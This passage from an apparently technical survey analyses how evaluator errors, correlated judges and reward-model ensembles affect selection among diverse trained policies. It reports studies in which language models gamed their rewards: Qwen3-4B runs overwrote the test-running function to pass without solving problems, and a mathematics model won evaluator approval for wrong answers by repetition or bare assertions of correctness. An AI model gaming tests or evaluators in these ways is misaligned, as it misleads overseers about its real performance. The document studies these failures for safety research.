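In some tasks, adding candidates worsened the results. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion of the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. When the task was to place a frying pan, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 75, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect strongly, so they are not typical.

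The researchers also tested a rule that rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With noise in the predicted positions, the selected action was still unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. With more candidates, there were more chances for an unsafe action to look safe. No filter that relies on the same predictions can remove such actions.

Soft selection reduces the effect of one overrated candidate. Instead of always taking the top score, it picks each candidate with a probability proportional to

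exp(β × score / s)

where s is the typical spread of scores and β controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. The table compares safe completion at 75 candidates.

| Error in the simulator | Always the top score | Soft selection | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 16 |
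| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 8 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 2 |

Each percentage comes from 600 runs. If the runs were independent, a gain of four points would be about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence. For each error, the table shows a favourable setting of β from the four that the researchers tried. Choosing settings by their results overstates the benefit for the same reason that best-of-n does, and a designer would have to choose β without knowing the error. Reweighting the safety and progress scores was no more dependable, since it helped in the tasks near people but made results worse overall when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

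Selecting a policy from a stored set differs from this experiment in two ways. The robot chose again every five steps, up to 40 times in a run. An owner chooses a policy once, so errors have fewer chances to matter. But the robot's candidates all came from one policy. A diverse set contains stranger behaviour, and an evaluator may be less accurate on behaviour it has rarely encountered.

### A bound on how far the winner's score can mislead

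Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a limit on this overstatement. Suppose an evaluator scores K candidates, and its errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The winner's score then exceeds its true value, on average, by at most

σ × √(2 log K)

That is 2.15σ for 10 candidates and 3.03σ for 100. If the evaluator also overrates every candidate by the same amount, that amount adds to the overstatement but doesn't change which candidate wins.

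The proof is short. Write z for the error on one candidate, and let λ be any positive number. The exponential of the largest λz is at most the sum of the exponentials for all K candidates, so

exp(λ × E[max z]) ≤ E[exp(λ × max z)] ≤ K × exp(λ²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[max z] ≤ (log K)/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side has its minimum, σ√(2 log K), at λ = √(2 log K)/σ. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error, so the same bound applies to it.

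Afrin and Shihab also give an upper limit of 2σ√(2 log K) on the average true value lost by choosing the highest-scoring candidate instead of the truly best one. Both limits grow slowly with the number of policies. Going from 10 to 100 raises them by 41%, while halving the evaluator's error halves them. An owner with a set of ten would usually gain more from evaluating those ten more accurately than from changing the size of the set.

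The limits hold only if σ describes the evaluator's errors on the policies in question. Training policies on the evaluator's scores could break this condition, since training would push them toward whatever the evaluator overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that the limits still hold when earlier scores influence which candidates come next, provided the errors on each new candidate stay as small as before. Keeping the scores used for selection out of training is therefore safer.

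### Panels of judges

An owner can reduce σ by averaging the scores of several judges, but the benefit depends on whether their errors are related. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Eight judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8. Even an unlimited number would count as only 2. In the table, σ is the error of a single judge.

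| Panel | Effective size | Limit for 10 candidates | Limit for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 1 | 2.15σ | 3.03σ |
| 8 judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.61σ | 2.28σ |
| 8 judges, unrelated errors | 8 | 0.76σ | 1.07σ |

Measured correlations between automated judges are often high, so the middle row is more realistic than the last.

The judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose the robot sweeps the dirt under a rug, and eight judges look at photographs of the floor and each give it 0.9. The scores would be the same whether the floor's true value was 0.9 and every judge was right, or 0.2 and every judge was 0.7 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to a candidate's true value and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores, and therefore all the disagreements, unchanged. Disagreement measures only the errors that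 differ between judges, and averaging would have removed most of those.

This is a problem for methods that treat disagreement as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever several value estimates, or several annotators, disagree. This cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. But the method assumes that the reward's error is never large where disagreement is small. The judges of the rug agree perfectly, so the method would not reduce their score.

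Detecting an error that all the judges share takes outside evidence, such as someone lifting the rug. If the owner compares the judges with a single imperfect check, the check's mistakes look exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two checks can distinguish the checks' mistakes from the judges' shared error, if the two checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. An exact test and a held-out judge would make a better pair than two similar language models.

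They also tested panels of judges on 320 school mathematics questions, with up to 32 answers to each from a small language model. Averaging five judges instead of using one raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points and made the winner's score less inflated. More elaborate rules, such as using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement, did not clearly select better answers than the plain average. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the test provides little evidence about choosing among mostly good candidates.

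### One policy trained against many rewards

A single policy can also prepare for many possible rewards. The robust method of Liu and colleagues, which maximizes value under the worst reward that keeps a correlation of r with the proxy, reduces to maximizing

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

where G is the proxy gain over the reference policy in standard deviations. Like the penalty method of Laidlaw and colleagues, it rewards proxy gain and discourages moving away from the reference policy. The difference is that it subtracts G² from χ², so it does not penalize the part of the change that earns the proxy gain.

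Liu and colleagues tested both methods with faulty proxies in five environments. The scores below are scaled so that the reference policy gets 0. The worst-case columns exclude situations that the reference policy never reached.

| Environment | True reward, penalty method | True reward, robust method | Worst case, penalty method | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
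| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The robust method did better in the worst case in every environment, and by a huge margin in traffic and the pandemic. Its true reward was higher in two environments and lower in three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because the strength of the penalty in the other method was tuned using the true reward, while Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case score.

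The worst-case scores are still all negative. The reference policy scores 0 by construction under every reward in the range, so keeping it would have been better by this measure. Training evidently did not find the best worst-case policy. A version based on the assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of known features achieved positive worst-case scores on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but only for rewards built from those features. When the test included features that the proxy lacked, its worst-case scores were negative.

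The results also depend heavily on r. In the tomato world, where the reference policy earned 5.96, the robust method earned between 6.65 and 8.24 when r was between 0.2 and 0.6. It earned at most 1.02 when r was 0.1 or when r was 0.7 or higher. In traffic, it beat the reference policy only when r was 0.3 or 0.4. A designer who misjudges how closely the proxy follows the true reward can therefore end up with a worse policy than the one they started with.

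A robust single policy is harder for a diverse set to beat than the policy that maximizes the proxy. By the minimax argument, if the possible rewards form a convex set, one randomized policy can do as well in the worst case as any set of policies, so wanting caution is not in itself a reason to keep several. The diverse set's advantage has to come from someone choosing among its policies after learning more about the true reward. Researchers could measure that advantage in these environments, which already have a faulty proxy, a true reward and results for cautious single policies. They would need to add a diverse set trained on the same proxy and a judge who chooses without using the proxy.

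## Errors shared by every policy in the set

Even a perfect judge can't choose well from a set in which every policy is bad. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves the corresponding limit for language models. If every model answers a question wrongly, any rule that picks one of their answers is wrong too, so the rule's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the probability that all the models are wrong. For a set of policies, β is the probability that coverage fails.

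Adding policies lowers β only if their faults are at least partly unrelated. Suppose each of ten policies has a 50% chance of being bad. If the chances are independent, all ten are bad about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that 20% of the time the reward has a fault that spoils every policy trained on it, and that otherwise each policy independently has a 37.5% chance of being bad. Each policy is still bad half the time, but all ten are bad about 20% of the time, and adding more policies cannot bring that below 20%.

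### Harms that no feature records

Suppose the cleaning robot can use a detergent whose fumes irritate people's lungs. The designer's only features are dirt removed and noise, and the proxy counts only dirt. The household cares about dirt and fumes but doesn't mind noise.

| Policy | Dirt removed | Noise | Fumes (not a feature) | Distance in ψ from the first policy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
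| Loud, with detergent | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.6 | | 0.40 |
| Quiet, with detergent | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Loud, with water | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

All three policies qualify at α = 0.9. The two detergent policies are far apart in ψ but equally bad for the lungs. Suppose the designer starts with the first policy and keeps adding whichever policy is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set. The designer then adds the quiet policy second. If the robot can also use detergent at any noise level between 0.1 and 0.9, the water policy comes tenth, after nine detergent policies that differ mainly in noise. The best policy in a set of five would have a true value of at most 0.40, although a policy worth 0.92 was available.

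DOMiNO's diversity reward doesn't prevent this, because using detergent earns the same diversity reward as using water if the dirt and noise are the same. Zahavy and colleagues point out that for any diverse set, there are some rewards under which some policies are better than others. The detergent policies do differ greatly under a reward that penalizes noise, but they score almost the same under the household's own reward. In the walking and standing tasks, where the features are joint positions and velocities, an overheating motor would not increase the distance between policies unless it changed how the body moved.

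Every policy in a set can also cause the same harm, one the reward omits, because they all have to reach the same minimum score. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about proxies that count only some of the things people value. Roughly, if each valued thing brings diminishing returns and increasing it requires giving up more and more of the others, the best outcome under the proxy can have an arbitrarily low true value. The result concerns a single optimum, but a high threshold puts similar pressure on every policy in a set. At α = 0.95, for example, every policy must use detergent in at least three runs out of eight.

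### Variety that makes no difference

Every policy in a set can also share a fault that the set's features record. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward depended on how likely an evaluator, here the same model, was to output "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising.

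Some of the late answers repeated the final result again and again. Others declared that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct. Policies that specialized in these two styles would look different to a reader and would be far apart on a measure based on wording, but both would win approval for wrong answers.

The same could happen with the simulated walker. Its standing policies include balancing on one leg with the other held forward or backward. If the proxy rewards height but the designer wants a robot that stays up when bumped, a set of ten different ways to balance on one leg contains no policy the designer can use.

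DOMiNO's version with a target distance makes this more likely, because policies can reach the target through irrelevant differences. Suppose ten binary features describe each policy, and only one of them records whether it uses an exploit. The squared distance between two policies is the number of features on which they differ. If the designer sets a target of five differences, a second policy can meet it exactly in 252 ways, 126 of which keep the exploit. Once the policies reach the target, only the proxy counts, so training favours those 126 if the exploit raises the proxy value. The version without a target would keep rewarding further differences, including dropping the exploit, as long as the minimum score allowed it.

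### Learned rewards where there is no data

When nobody can write down a reward, designers often train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which of two runs a person would prefer. The network has little relevant data for situations that did not occur in the runs used to train it. Diversity objectives make such situations more common because they reward each policy for behaving differently from the others.

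McKinney and colleagues tested how well new policies do when they learn from a finished reward model. They first trained a policy and a reward model together. The policy produced runs, a computer compared pairs of them using the true reward with some random error, and the reward model learned from the comparisons. The researchers then froze the reward model, trained new policies on it from scratch, and scored those policies by the true reward.

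In HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, McKinney and colleagues repeated the reward learning ten times for each training budget and trained five new policies each time. A larger budget gave the original policy more practice between comparisons without adding any comparisons, and it made the original policy better but the new ones worse. With the largest budget, 8 million steps, most of the comparisons involved good runs, while with 1 million steps they covered good and bad runs more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained mostly on good runs gives poor guidance to a policy that is still behaving badly. They did not see this effect in small grid worlds.

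A different failure occurred in one of the grid worlds, which had two rooms joined by a doorway and rewarded the agent for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data from outside it and sometimes gave a square outside a higher score than any square inside. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

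Averaging reward models can help a lot, but it helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose the true reward is 1 inside and 0 outside, and the reward model is right about the inside. On 20 unvisited squares outside, its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The chance that at least one of these squares scores above 1 is 62%. Averaging five models with unrelated errors cuts that chance to 0.2%. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls only to 27%.

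These experiments tested a faulty reward but not a diverse set. But every policy after the first in such a set is in a similar position to McKinney and colleagues' new policies, because it has to find new behaviour under a reward that nobody is correcting. If the reward wrongly gives one outside square a high score, the policies can all go there by different routes. That score also raises the threshold, as the covered sensor did, which may exclude the policies that stay inside.

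### The same exploit in separate training runs

The simplest way to get several policies is to train the same model several times, but every run may produce the same exploit. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. The model could overwrite the function in the environment that ran the tests, and so pass without solving the problem. Nothing in the prompts or earlier training encouraged it to do so.

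Each setting had ten runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data. The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if its exploits outnumbered its correct answers, or if its accuracy fell below half the untrained model's. All ten runs on hard problems, of which the untrained model solved 20%, ended in reward hacking. Six of the ten runs did on an easier mix, of which it solved 49%, and reward hacking began about 70 steps later. Wong and colleagues suggest that easier problems let the model earn more reward from correct answers, which discourages the exploit. Training for twice as long on the easier problems changed the results very little.

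If each run has a 60% chance of learning the exploit, independently of the others, a set of five contains at least one honest policy 92% of the time. The result on hard problems is much worse for a set, because all ten runs learned the exploit. Ten runs are too few to establish that the true rate is 100%, since a rate of 74% would still produce ten exploits in ten runs about 5% of the time. The runs also had no diversity objective. Such an objective might have preserved an honest policy, or it might have produced ten different ways of overwriting the tests.

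### Mistakes that different models share

Using policies or judges from different companies seems a natural way to avoid shared faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by counting how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
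|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models agreed more often when they had the same developer or architecture. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. So a designer can't assume that models from different companies are independent.

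Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. On questions with four options, two such models that are each right 60% of the time would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4/3 = 41% of questions. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.32. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups.

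Shared mistakes also affect selection, because a judge with the same misconception as a policy will approve the policy's mistake. When Goel and colleagues used nine language models as judges, each gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same test, 51% to 41%.

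These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern continues in 2026. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language-model judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, making them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four judges was worth only about 1.5 independent judges.

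Shared mistakes don't always prevent a set from containing a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Common training is only one possible reason that models agree on wrong answers. Some wrong options are tempting enough that unrelated models may choose the same one. Answering exam questions also differs from training on a faulty reward, where optimization pushes the policy toward outputs that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. The correlations give reason for caution about judges and policies with similar origins, but they do not measure how often the policies in a diverse set would share an exploit.

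### Reward-model ensembles

In 2023, several groups tried to prevent overoptimization by combining reward models, on the theory that an answer would rarely fool all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a larger model's score as the true reward. In some tests they reversed a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

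- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a multiple of the variance

With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score across several reward models or penalizing variance among their scores led to no overoptimization. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization when some comparisons were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

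Taking the lowest score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail with real human preferences. The team trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

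Combining reward models helped more when they were pretrained separately. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, and a still larger model compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five that were pretrained separately.

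But some exploits got high scores from every member of the ensemble. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the outputs did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be false. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members' scores differ on borderline answers but may all be wrong in the same way on answers far from their training data, which are the answers that optimization produces.

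In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that when n reward models are averaged, the gap between the trained model's true reward and the best achievable under a given KL penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the reward models' errors average to zero, and they leave systematic bias to future work.

The effect of a bias is easy to work out. If every model has the same bias b and independent noise with standard deviation s, the typical error of their average is

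√(b² + s²/n)

With b = 0.3 and s = 0.5, this is 0.58 for one model, 0.34 for ten and 0.30 for a hundred. Training also magnifies the remaining bias. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/λ). If all the models overrate an answer by 0.3, its probability relative to that of a correctly rated answer therefore rises by a factor of about 20 at λ = 0.1 and about 400 at λ = 0.05, however many models are averaged.

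Rentschler and Roberts tried to prevent the collapse in their mathematics training by averaging the judgments of four evaluators from different families: the Qwen model in training and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model learned styles of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved even when the answer was wrong. Using models from different developers did not make the evaluators independent enough, at least at this small size.

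### Making the errors less alike

The designer can try to address an omitted harm by recording more features. If the designer adds fumes to ψ, the water policy is 0.61 away from the first policy instead of 0.08, and it joins the set third instead of tenth. But even with a separate feature for every state and action, fumes don't affect the distance between policies unless the state includes air quality or shows which cleaner the robot is using. A longer feature list also increases irrelevant variety, because policies can differ in more ways while keeping the same exploit. The designer can limit this by giving more weight to features that describe possible harms, but that requires some idea of what those harms are.

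Using rewards from separate sources addresses the errors of learned rewards and those that come from a common origin. For example, different people could supply the comparisons, and different base models could learn from them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that separate pretraining helps even when everything else is the same. The improvement was modest, though, and the collapse with four evaluators shows that it may not be enough. Separate sources also don't help with a harm that they all omit. If everyone compares the cleaning robot's runs on video, nobody can smell the fumes, so the comparisons won't account for them.

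A lower α helps when the threshold is what makes the policies alike. It can admit an honest policy that scores much less than an exploit, as in the covered-sensor example. The water policy qualifies at α = 0.9 but not at 0.95. A lower α doesn't direct training towards such a policy, so it leaves the problem of omitted features unsolved. It may also make learned rewards less reliable by letting policies move further from the behaviour that people compared.

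An outside check uses information that the reward, the features and the usual judges lack. In principle, it can expose an error from any of these sources if it measures the harm in question. An air monitor would distinguish the water policy from the other two even if their successor features were very similar. But if every policy in the set uses detergent, the owner learns only that none is acceptable and has to train again.

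Occasional checks can also help during training. Rentschler and Roberts gave their evaluator the correct answer on a small fraction of the training prompts. With answers for 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the long training that had caused the collapse. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This worked better than adding three more evaluators, and in many tasks people could check 1% of the answers by hand. However, all the questions in this test were of the same kind, so an exploit that failed on the checked questions would probably fail on the rest too. A household robot does many different jobs, and a check on one may be little evidence about another.

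### Signs of a shared error

If every policy has a habit that is rare in the data behind the reward, the reward may be overrating it. This comparison revealed the jump in lists from 8% to about half of all answers. Counting habits doesn't require the true reward, but someone must first think of what to count. Eisenstein and colleagues found their examples by hand. Some new habits are improvements, and a harmful policy, such as one that gives off fumes, may look normal.

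Designers can also test a learned reward by freezing it and training new policies from scratch, as McKinney and colleagues recommend. If the new policies behave badly, the reward is at fault. Good behaviour is weaker evidence that the reward is right, because the new policies may share a harm that nobody is measuring. If ten separate runs arrive at the same unusual strategy, it deserves a closer look, but it may be the best way to do the job.

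Comparing judges in pairs can miss a joint failure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* proves that the correlations between pairs do not determine β. In all three patterns below, each of three judges is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, just as they would be if their errors were unrelated.

| Pattern of errors | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong |
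|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Always an even number wrong | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Always an odd number wrong | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

If three policies each fail half the time and the failures of every pair are uncorrelated, the chance that all three fail together can still be anywhere from 0% to 25%. Measuring disagreement among the judges' scores doesn't solve this problem, because it can't reveal an error that all the judges share, as Afrin and Shihab proved.

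Counting joint failures directly, using cases where someone knows the right answer, is more reliable. The study of nine judges did this and found that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. But if 100 trials produce no joint failure, β could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. The estimate also applies only to jobs like the ones tested and to harms that someone measured. For example, if every policy in the set uses detergent and nobody measured the air, all 100 trials could count as successes.
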